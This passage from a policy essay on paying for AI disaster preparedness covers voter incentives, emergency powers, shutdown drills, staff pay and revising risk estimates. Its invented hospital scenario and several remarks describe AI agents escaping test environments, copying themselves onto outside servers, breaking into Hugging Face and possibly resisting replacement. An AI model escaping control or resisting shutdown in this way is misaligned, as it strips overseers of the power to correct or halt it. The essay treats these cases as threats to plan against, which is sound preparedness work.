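The survey results and the election results could both be correct. People taking a survey learn what a governor has spent, but few voters know this in a real election. In Healy and Malhotra's main data, federal preparedness spending never exceeded $1.59 per person over the three years before an election, so it was easy to miss. If voters' ignorance explains the difference, they would reward preparation once they heard about it.

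The other possibility is that voters care too little about prevention for it to affect their vote. They may sincerely favour it when a researcher asks, then vote on taxes or crime. The debris removal result is some evidence for this, because residents can see crews clearing their streets, yet the president's party gained no detectable electoral benefit from paying for the work.

An experiment in a real election could help show whether voters fail to reward preparation only because they don't know about it. Researchers could choose half of a state's districts at random and write to every household there about what the governor had spent on flood defences. If lack of information is the reason, the governor should do better in those districts. The closest evidence so far comes from Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and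 involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties with these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this.

A similar experiment could show half of a state's legislators how strongly voters support prevention. If those legislators voted for no more prevention than the other half, misjudging what voters want would not be the main problem. Until somebody runs these experiments, politicians should assume that preparation will not win votes if voters don't hear about it.

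### What carries over to AI

Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparation because natural disasters are common. In 95% of their records, a county had suffered at least one event that caused $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so nobody can calculate an equivalent of their $15 figure, and a government should not use that figure to justify spending on AI preparation.

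The survey results may not apply to AI either. Bechtel and Mannino could use Katrina to explain the value of preparation, but there has been no AI disaster that everyone remembers. Also, unlike a flood wall, which protects a particular town, a better way to shut down AI agents protects people in many countries who will never hear of it.

On the other hand, many people already fear AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* reports a June 2026 survey in which nearly 80% preferred mandatory standards for AI to no regulation. Politicians may therefore win votes by being strict with AI companies, but voters who want strict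 rules may not care about disaster preparations, such as hospitals keeping paper records.

The finding about direct payments seems the most likely to apply to AI disasters. A government that sent money to victims after one would probably get more credit than an earlier government that had paid for backup systems.

### Devices that work without voters' gratitude

A government can make preparation continue even when it wins no votes. The table compares five ways to do this.

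| Device | Why the work continues | Example for AI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | Officials or companies break the law if they stop | Developers must report serious incidents | People do the legal minimum |
| Protected budget | Parliament commits the money for several years | Ten years of funding for a response team | The money continues after the work has become useless |
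| Independent body that reports to parliament | Ministers have to answer its criticisms in public | A yearly verdict on each entry in the AI risk register | Ministers reply politely and change nothing |
| Scheduled exercise | The date arrives even if AI is not in the news | A yearly rehearsal of halting escaped agents | Organisers make it too easy, or nobody fixes the faults |
| Powers and draft laws prepared in advance | Officials can act on the first day of a crisis | A power to demand information from developers | Officials don't know the plan, or misuse the powers |

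Statutory duties are hard to abandon, but creating them takes time. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was carried over from the previous parliamentary session and had reached only the report stage in the House of Commons by May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

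Governments can also place duties on themselves. The plans for AI incidents that Britain announced in October 2026 have no timetable. A law could set one, for example by requiring ministers to rehearse each scenario on the AI risk register every two years.

A protected budget prevents a later government from quietly cutting the work, but it can also protect waste like the payments to the Baltimore vaccine factory. An independent body could check for such waste. Britain's Climate Change Committee is a possible model, since it reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress and ministers must respond.

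Britain's War Books, which set out what each part of the government should do when war began, show why plans need rehearsal. Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have produced the 1939 edition without existing emergency powers and earlier editions going back to 1911. But he also uses the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant who worked on the plans, to question the assumption that officials who had never seen the book could put it into action.

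A scheduled exercise whose results are published by an independent body is probably the best value. It costs little, and people can judge the results even in a year without a disaster. If the problem is that voters don't know how well the government has prepared, publicity might even win it some votes.

### Emergency powers for AI incidents

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied on fragile voluntary commitments from companies. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the centre's proposals. In an emergency, the government could obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take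 part in regular tests of the country's readiness. The centre based the plan on Britain's approach to biological threats.

These powers would help with parts of the invented hospital scenario. Officials could make the developer list the servers its agents had contacted and help hospitals remove the agents. Restricting public access to the model would achieve less, because the agents would already be running on computers outside the developer's control. Many leading developers are American, and a British minister may struggle to enforce an order against a company whose staff and servers are abroad. TIME suggested that other countries might copy the proposal.

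Officials also need to know when to use such powers. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined cases where people fail to restrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs are, and governments depend heavily on developers' own tests.

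Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already ranks cyber incidents by severity. The top three categories, which include "national cyber emergency", count as nationally significant. In its 2025 review, the centre put 204 of 429 incidents in those categories, according to POST. A similar scale for AI could use the number of escaped copies, how long they had been running and which services they had reached.

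Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should decide in advance who must act at each level of danger and rehearse those decisions. Governments should consider making incident reports compulsory and should protect employees who raise concerns. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

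### The danger of permanent emergencies

The Cato Institute objected in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has occurred. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but these laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many also let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. A governor could use these powers against AI on the basis of public anxiety.

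Covid-19 showed the drawback of settling the limits on governors' emergency powers late. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and opinions about them had become partisan.

The Cato Institute proposes requiring objective evidence, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved, before a governor can declare an AI emergency. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available for AI incidents but exclude the most sweeping ones.

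These limits are sensible and conflict less than one might expect with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal, since both require legislation before a crisis. The hard part is deciding what evidence is enough. The Cato Institute says a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, but when agents escape from a test, the developer may have the only evidence. The institute's example of a trigger, an AI system disrupting the power grid, would come too late to contain the agents.

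A law could deal with this by granting weak powers early and strong powers only after independent experts confirm the danger. Here is an invented version for the hospital scenario.

| Stage | Trigger | What the government may do | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A developer's agents leave a test environment | Demand information from the developer | After 30 days |
| Incident | Independent experts confirm that copies are still running on outside servers after 24 hours | Order the developer to stop related tests and help remove the copies | After 14 days, unless parliament votes to continue |
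| Emergency | Agents disrupt an essential service, or experts expect them to within days | Restrict access to the model and order internet providers to block the agents | After 14 days, unless parliament votes to continue on new evidence |

A false alarm at the warning stage would mean some lost time and extra paperwork for the developer. The experts would need security clearance and would have to be available at short notice, because the second stage depends on a quick answer.

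### Measures worth having if the risk is small

Governments can avoid part of the argument about probabilities by choosing measures they would not regret whether the risk proves large or small. In August 2026, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues proposed 23 such measures to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They were unsure how dangerous this automation would be.

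They set five conditions. A measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should barely slow the use of existing AI. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk proves unlikely. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. The measures they think pass include incident-reporting rules and technologies that help society recover from disruption. They oppose laws forcing companies to publish the science behind their models, but would like companies to do so voluntarily.

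Suppose, using invented figures, that paper procedures in hospitals cost $60 million a year and save $50 million by reducing the harm from ordinary computer failures. If the AI risk turns out to be zero, the government has lost $10 million a year. In the same case, requiring a licence for every new AI model would lose the whole $5 billion if it delayed $5 billion of useful products a year, so the hospital procedures pass the test and the licence fails.

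The main weakness of this approach is that it gives more weight to the regret of acting than to the regret of doing nothing. If the risk is large, a government could regret taking only cheap measures far more than it would have regretted paying for expensive ones. Whether a measure is cheap also depends on who pays. The invented fund's package against self-spreading agents takes half its budget, but $50 million is a small sum for a national government. The low-regret test is therefore useful for deciding what to do first while people still disagree about the probability, but it can't show that an expensive measure isn't worth its cost.

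### Who writes the law after a disaster

Fist and colleagues also worry that a political backlash against AI could produce badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. AI companies seem to expect a backlash too. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from 9 October, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen politically after an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

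The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI confirmed to Axios that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The article doesn't name them or define "major", so their prediction is hard to compare with the LEAP experts' forecasts. Their view is better evidence of what companies are preparing for than of the risk itself.

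The campaign group ControlAI has also drafted a complete British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence and create powers to monitor and control AI systems. The ban would be permanent, which is a much bigger step than a temporary emergency power.

After a disaster, legislators would have days or weeks to act and would probably start from whatever draft already existed. If the government had no draft of its own, that text would come from companies protecting their business or campaigners with a fixed goal. A parliamentary committee could publish a draft emergency law now, while companies, campaigners and civil-liberties groups have time to find its mistakes.

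## Rewarding staff and teams inside organisations

Laws and insurance act on a company as a whole, but its employees run the drills, report the faults and decide how long to test a model. The simplest way to reward them for preparedness would be a $10,000 bonus for each year without a catastrophe. If a safety engineer halves a 1% yearly risk, her chance of getting the bonus rises from 99% to 99.5%, so her expected pay rises by $50. With 1,000 staff, the company would spend about $9.9 million a year on average even if nobody changed anything. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.)

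Holding the money back for longer helps a little. If the company instead paid her $100,000 after ten years without a catastrophe, halving the risk throughout would be worth about $4,700 to her, or $470 a year. But she may well leave before then, and one engineer rarely controls the whole risk. Both schemes also give staff a reason to keep quiet about an incident that might cost everyone the bonus.

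### Measures that give results every year

Suppose the company pays the same $10,000 for passing an unannounced shutdown drill, and good preparation raises the chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Preparing is then worth $4,000, which is 80 times as much as under the quiet-year bonus.

Drills also provide better evidence of a team's skill than quiet years do. If a strong team passes 90% of drills and a weak one passes 60%, and each has one drill a month, the strong team has an 89% chance of passing at least ten in a year and the weak team has an 8% chance. Ten or more passes in a year would then favour "strong" over "weak" by about 11 to 1, whereas ten quiet years favoured "the preparation worked" by only 1.05 to 1. However, drills test only the events that somebody thought to rehearse.

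Staff can game any of these measures, so each one needs a check.

| What to reward | How staff could game it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of unannounced drills | Find out the date, or practise only the usual drill | An outsider chooses the time and changes the fault |
| Time to detect and contain a planted fault | Look for signs of a test, or declare success too early | The tester plants an unknown number of faults and decides when they have gone |
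| Defects found and fixed | Create defects, split one into several, or close them without a repair | Somebody else rates their severity and retests a sample a month later |
| Near misses reported | Send in trivia and hide the embarrassing cases | An auditor compares the reports with automatic logs |
| Accurate forecasts | Pick easy questions, or forecast events they control | Everyone answers the same questions, and nobody forecasts their own project |

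In the hospital scenario, the developer has 72 hours to halt every escaped copy of its agents. A tester could release a harmless program that copies itself across the company's servers, and record when someone notices it and when the last copy stops. If the team announces success after 20 hours but the tester finds a copy still running after 50 hours, the team has not yet contained the program.

Rewards tied to near misses need the most care, because a bonus for having few teaches staff to hide them and a bonus for having many encourages trivial reports. It is better to reward the share of near misses that staff report. For example, if the logs contain 20 attempts by agents to reach an outside network and staff reported 15 of them, the team scores 75%. A month with more near misses doesn't lower the score if staff report the same share. This method works only for events that are logged.

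Forecasts are useful mainly for questions that resolve within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test, because scoring rules barely reward accuracy about very rare events.

### When pay draws people away from safety

Even a well-checked measure covers only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled mathematically what happens when an employer can measure only some of a person's tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to concentrate on the tested skills. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to the test to improve her own rating.

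In a simple version of their model, an employee divides her effort between two tasks, and the employer sees an imperfect measure of each, x₁ and x₂. Her pay is β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where β is a fixed wage and each α is the rate for one measure. The burden of working depends on her total effort, so putting more into one task makes the other more burdensome. Raising α₁ therefore draws effort away from the second task. The employer could normally offset this by raising α₂, but not if nobody can measure the second task. The harder the second task is to measure, the lower α₁ should be, and sometimes a fixed wage alone is best.

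For example, an engineer on a fixed wage spends 30 hours a week building features and 10 looking for faults nobody has listed. Those 10 hours avoid $5,000 of expected loss. If a bonus for features persuades her to spend all 40 hours on them, the extra features earn $2,000, so the company is $3,000 a week worse off before paying the bonus. This assumes she would look for faults without extra pay, which is plausible for someone who chose safety work but less so for someone who finds it a chore.

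The same reasoning applies to drill bonuses. A team with a large bonus for shutdown drills will get very good at those drills and may stop looking for other dangers. The company should keep the bonus modest and change what the drills test.

The conflict is sharper when a safety team works beside a product team with revenue targets. Suppose a product manager will get a $200,000 bonus for launching on time and thinks an extra safety test has a 20% chance of making her miss the date. Ordering the test would cost her $40,000 on average, 800 times what the engineer gains from halving the risk under the quiet-year bonus. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

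Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. An AI developer could cut the launch bonus, or pay it only after a separate team has approved the model. They also find that rules can replace incentives when performance is hard to measure. Toyota did something like this after Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami, when it required suppliers to hold enough computer chips for up to six months of production. During the worldwide chip shortage in the first half of 2021, Toyota ran at 92% of capacity while Ford and GM managed 60%, according to the management writers Day and Dennis. Other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

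The model also implies that it is better to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. For an AI developer, that means paying safety researchers mostly fixed salaries and giving product staff bonuses. But if the product team can ignore what the researchers find, separating the jobs just lets product staff treat safety as someone else's responsibility, so the researchers also need the power to delay a launch. All this is theory, and the model does not show how large these effects would be in an AI company.

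### Evidence from nuclear power and aviation

Two of the best-documented arrangements in older high-hazard industries are peer review among American nuclear operators and confidential reporting by American pilots.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit and grade each plant about every two years, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often indicate a fault, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the early 2000s. Peer review can't account for the whole decline, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident. Staff anxious about their plant's figures might also hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The industry's measure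 reduces that temptation by excluding manual shutdowns.

Profit did not obviously undermine safety at American nuclear reactors. Around the turn of the century, roughly half of them passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power on the open market. In a 2014 study, the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that were not sold. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and some measures improved, even though the plants also ran more efficiently. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner gains from preventing faults. This incentive may be weaker for AI companies, because a model can keep earning money while it has a dangerous fault that nobody has found.

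NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as there was no accident or crime. NASA removes names before sharing the report. The system has collected more than two million reports, so people will evidently admit mistakes when they are protected and the report doesn't go directly to their employer or the regulator. The system's effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is, since reporting is voluntary.

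AI developers could copy the reporting system more easily than the peer review, because they could all report to a neutral body, whereas reviewers from a rival company might learn commercial secrets.

### What AI developers disclose about pay and drills

Staff at the leading AI developers receive much of their pay in shares. OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. If a launch raised the company's value by 1%, an award of that size would gain $15,000. OpenAI has also advertised for a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, so even the person in charge of extreme risks would gain from a rising share price. Shares give staff a reason to avoid a scandal, but not to prevent all the harm from a catastrophe, because shareholders would bear only part of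 it.

Anthropic published details of its executives' pay in October 2026, when it filed to go public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that most of their target pay is equity they receive over time, intended to retain them and tie their interests to long-term shareholder value. Their 2026 awards depend on their staying at the company and on the share sale going ahead. The reported terms include no target for drills, incidents or safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that the founders have said they will give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. This should weaken the financial motive for them but not for other staff.

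An independent trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission elects most of the company's board. The trust's chair receives a fixed yearly fee, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would suggest for work that is hard to measure. Outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. About three-quarters of that pay depends on the share price, which is hard to justify for a director such as Vas Narasimhan, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee and may have to recommend delaying a profitable model.

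It is difficult to compare how far companies link pay to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, but none covers this.

The institute asked developers about emergency drills. Z.ai, a Chinese company, ticked every item on the list, including a live drill in the past year. Anthropic referred the institute to its published documents. OpenAI replied in its own words that it has response plans, staff on call and the ability to return quickly to an earlier model worldwide, but it did not mention a live drill. It went back to an earlier model in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. That was a useful test of the procedure, but escaped agents might resist being replaced, unlike an outdated chatbot.

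Z.ai said it could return to an earlier model within 12 hours, but none of these answers included measured results from a drill, so outsiders can't tell a serious drill from a token one. Z.ai's answer is especially hard to assess because the company has not published a safety framework.

It is also unclear how many people do this work. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Companies could publish a regular count of staff in preparedness roles with little effort, though they could inflate it by relabelling jobs.

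### Who can raise an alarm or stop a release

Staff will report problems only if they expect to keep their jobs. By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute scored nine companies' policies out of 10, using public documents and survey answers and counting missing information as zero. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and the other five got 1.0 or less. Every company scored zero on monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends and on measuring how well its reporting system works. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so AI developers could do the same.

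A written policy doesn't show how a company treats staff who use it. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two days after its president signed a White House accord that included working with outside auditors or evaluators. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that one of the three had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny acting outside their jobs, and one says he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in the dispute, and OpenAI has not published its evidence.

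Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators. OpenAI's policy had scored zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic's and Google's had scored 10. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who made the report. Because a private evaluator is not a government authority, a company that wants staff to speak openly to evaluators should say in writing what they may share.

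It is often unclear who has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its own Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Its trust can elect and remove most of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The company's co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Replacing directors may eventually change a company's policy, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

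### Promotion, authority and the danger of rewarding alarm

Promotion may matter more to staff than a small bonus. A company could count a well-run drill towards promotion as it counts a successful launch. It could also let the head of preparedness delay any release by two weeks unless the board overrules the delay in writing. Day and Dennis recommend making one person accountable for each looming threat, a lesson Dennis learned from experience. In 2015 he and his colleagues warned New Zealand businesses that a pandemic could break their supply chains, but neither companies nor the government made noticeable changes.

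Cancelling a launch is the hardest decision to reward, because nobody will see the harm it prevented. The company could record the evidence it had at the time and ask independent reviewers whether that evidence made cancelling reasonable. If it did, the company could publicly name the people responsible, with their consent. The reviewers should not know whether a rival later released something similar without trouble, because one safe release is weak evidence about a small risk.

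Rewarding people for cancelling launches can create the opposite problem. If people win promotion by stopping launches, they will find reasons to stop them, much as managers ordered every possible Y2K repair to protect themselves. How likely a fault must be to justify a delay depends on the costs of each. If a delay costs $2 million and would prevent a fault from doing $100 million of harm, the company should delay whenever the chance of the fault exceeds 2%.

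Managers can set a reward for testers to match that threshold. Suppose a tester earns $5,000 for an alarm if further checks confirm the fault, but must first spend an hour, worth $100, writing up her evidence. It pays her to raise the alarm when the chance of a fault is above 2%. She would raise alarms about almost anything if they took no effort, and would keep quiet about real dangers if the paperwork took a week. An alarm right at the threshold will be false 49 times in 50, so managers must not penalise her for false alarms. They should also give equal credit to a tester who shows that a feared fault isn't there.

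## Keeping the list and its probabilities up to date

A confirmed fault or a failed drill helps a funder only if somebody uses it to revise the estimates. The invented fund needs to do this both on a fixed date, such as every 1 January, and after a trigger, which is an event it has named in advance.

If reviews happened only on fixed dates, the fund could go on buying the wrong packages for almost a year after a serious incident. If they happened only when triggered, the estimates would rise after incidents but never fall during calm periods, because people rarely call a meeting when nothing has happened. Suppose the true danger is tiny but produces a minor scare in one year out of ten. There is a 65% chance of at least one scare in a decade, and the fund would then keep its raised estimate indefinitely. Triggers can also miss slow changes, such as AI models getting slightly better at biology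 every month.

Each trigger for a review has to be defined as precisely as an entry on the list, or people will argue about whether it has happened. The fund might start a review whenever a developer's agents enter another organisation's computers without permission, a new model matches expert virologists on a laboratory test, or a developer fails two shutdown drills in a row. Staff would then have 14 days to revise the entries the event affects, and could leave the rest until January.

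### One revision from start to finish

A full revision could have seven steps:

1. **Freeze the old estimates.** Staff save every probability, loss range and reason, so that nobody can later claim to have expected what happened.
2. **Gather evidence.** They collect near misses, drill results, model tests and new research, including anything that suggests the danger is smaller than they thought.
3. **Estimate again.** Estimators see the evidence, the threshold and the period, but not the old probability.
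4. **Explain each change.** Staff compare the new estimate with the old one and write down what moved it.
5. **Rank again.** They recalculate how much loss each package avoids per dollar.
6. **Move money,** within limits the fund has already agreed.
7. **Record errors.** They score the forecasts that have come due and list any events that no entry covered.

Hiding the old probability matters because people tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. An old estimate is more relevant than a number from a wheel, so people would probably rely on it even more.

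When new people estimate a risk, their figure can differ from the old one even if the evidence hasn't changed. The fund can check for this by giving half of the new estimators last year's evidence and the other half this year's. Suppose the old estimate was 0.1%, the group with the old evidence says 0.2%, and the group with the new evidence says 0.3%. The new evidence accounts for only the rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, and the rest of the increase comes from asking different people.

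The written explanations also help the fund avoid cutting a team's money because its work succeeded. If C's probability falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, the team's work may have made the world safer, or the danger may always have been smaller than people thought. The fund can distinguish these cases by comparing its estimates of the probability with and without that work. If only the estimate with the work has fallen, the team is preventing more risk than before and should keep its money. If both estimates have halved, the same work prevents half as much risk, and the money may do more good elsewhere.

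### Ord's review of his own estimates

Few people who publish such probabilities return to them in public, but the philosopher Toby Ord has. His 2020 book *The Precipice* estimated the chance that various dangers would cause human extinction, or permanently destroy humanity's potential, over the next hundred years. His estimates were 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours. In February 2024, his *The Precipice Revisited* reviewed what had changed.

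He separates changes in a danger from changes in what people know about it. Climate change provides an example of each. Countries had lowered the risk by emitting less carbon than the worst projections had assumed. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The planet's sensitivity to carbon had not changed, but scientists had learned that the extreme outcomes were less likely than they had thought.

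Ord concluded that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. That is reasonable for a book about the fate of humanity, but it would not work for a budget. Ord had originally given climate change and nuclear war the same probability, so nuclear war should now rank higher, but readers can't tell by how much. Scenario C would lose its funding if its probability halved, and estimates as coarse as Ord's would not show a change of that size.

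Ord's written reasons have remained more useful than his numbers. One was that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020, are not inherently agents, so the classic story of an AI that outmanoeuvres its makers didn't directly apply. He expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from them. By July 2026 they had, and some of those agents had broken into Hugging Face. Because Ord published his reasons as well as "1 in 10", anyone updating his estimate today can see which argument has weakened.

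### What a year without a near miss shows

Scenario C, in which people lose control of self-spreading agents, had a yearly probability of 0.1% when the fund first ranked its list. To revise that figure, the fund needs some idea of what it would expect to see if the danger were larger or smaller. Suppose it considers two possibilities. In a dangerous world, the yearly risk is 1% and near misses occur in 50% of years. In a safer world, the yearly risk is 0.01% and near misses occur in 10% of years. The fund gives the dangerous world a 9% chance and the safer one 91%, which makes the overall risk 9% × 1% + 91% × 0.01%, or about 0.1%. (All these figures are invented.)

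The chance of being in the dangerous world and seeing a near miss is 9% × 50%, or 4.5%. The chance of being in the safer world and seeing one is 91% × 10%, or 9.1%. If a near miss occurs, the dangerous world therefore accounts for 4.5 of every 13.6 cases, or 33%, and the overall risk rises to 0.34%. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| What the fund sees | Chance of the dangerous world | Yearly risk | Loss C's package avoids per dollar |
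|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9% | 0.10% | $3.96 |
| A year with a near miss | 33% | 0.34% | $13.50 |
| A year without one | 5% | 0.06% | $2.46 |
| Two years without one | 3% | 0.04% | $1.57 |
| Two years without one, if the fund hears of only half | 6% | 0.07% | $2.70 |

C keeps its funding as long as its probability is above 0.05%. After two years without a near miss, its probability has fallen to 0.04%, so the fund should spend the money on A or D instead. A year without a near miss is much more informative than a year without a catastrophe. If the fund knew only that no catastrophe had happened, one year would lower its estimate from 0.099% to 0.098%.

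In the last row, the fund hears about only half of the years with near misses, so two years without a report are weaker evidence of safety. The estimate stays at 0.07% and C keeps its money. The estimate would fall below 0.05% only after four such years. A fund that wrongly believed it heard about everything would drop C after two, and a developer could cause the same mistake by hiding its near misses. The fund should therefore estimate the detection rate separately, for example by planting harmless test cases and counting how many are reported.

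Better detection can make risk estimates too high. When a law first requires developers to report incidents, the number of reports will probably rise even if the systems are no more dangerous. Estimators who compare the new total with the old one would mistake the extra reports for greater danger.

The calculation also treats the world as fixed, although AI systems change every year. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that new systems make the earlier record irrelevant, in which case the chance of the dangerous world returns to 9%. Two years without a near miss would then leave C at about 0.055%, which is just high enough for it to keep its money. Old evidence about AI should therefore count for somewhat less with each new generation of models.

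New capabilities can change a risk estimate even when no incident has occurred. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Someone who considers only these two cases and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 0.26%. If new test results led her to think rapid progress was 40% likely, her estimate would rise to 0.45%. She could make this update in a few minutes, without surveying the panel again.

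### How often real lists change

| Who revises | What they revise | How often |
|---|---|---|
| British officials | The classified risk assessment | Several times a year |
| British officials | The public National Risk Register | No fixed interval; recent editions in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026 |
| US Department of Homeland Security | A report on global catastrophic risk | Every ten years |
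| Anthropic | Its Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| AI developers that sign the EU's code of practice | Reports on their most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Large AI developers under California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act | Their safety frameworks | At least once a year |
| The LEAP expert panel | Forecasts | About once a month, but the topics change |

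Britain has moved furthest towards continuous revision. It published eight editions of its National Risk Register between 2008 and 2023, according to CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. Officials now update risks in the classified assessment several times a year, when a risk changes or new evidence appears, according to the government's response to the Covid-19 inquiry (UK Government, 2025). The *National Risk Register 2025* (UK Government, 2025) was the first public edition to draw on this process.

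The process still runs in regular cycles, according to the UK Government's July progress update (2025). The update also describes a rule that other list-keepers could copy to link new estimates to preparation. If the estimated impact of a risk rises substantially, officials make it a priority for a national exercise.

The 2026 register shows that officials can update a risk without waiting for a disaster. They raised the impact of a water supply failure to the highest score because further analysis had found much worse effects on essential services. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) notes that water failure and a pandemic are now the two most severe risks on the list. But the public register took two years to include "digital resilience failure", an entry the UK government based on the faulty software update that disrupted computers worldwide in July 2024. The government published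 the edition with that entry on 14 July 2026, days before the Hugging Face breach became public. Officials may already have revised the classified version, but businesses and charities that rely on the public one can't see any changes.

Officials are also reviewing how the assessment method could include several scenarios for each risk, and will apply the results from 2027, according to a progress report by the UK Government (2026). A new method can make a risk appear to rise or fall when nothing else has changed. Estimating every entry with both the old and new methods for one cycle would show how much of each change comes from the method.

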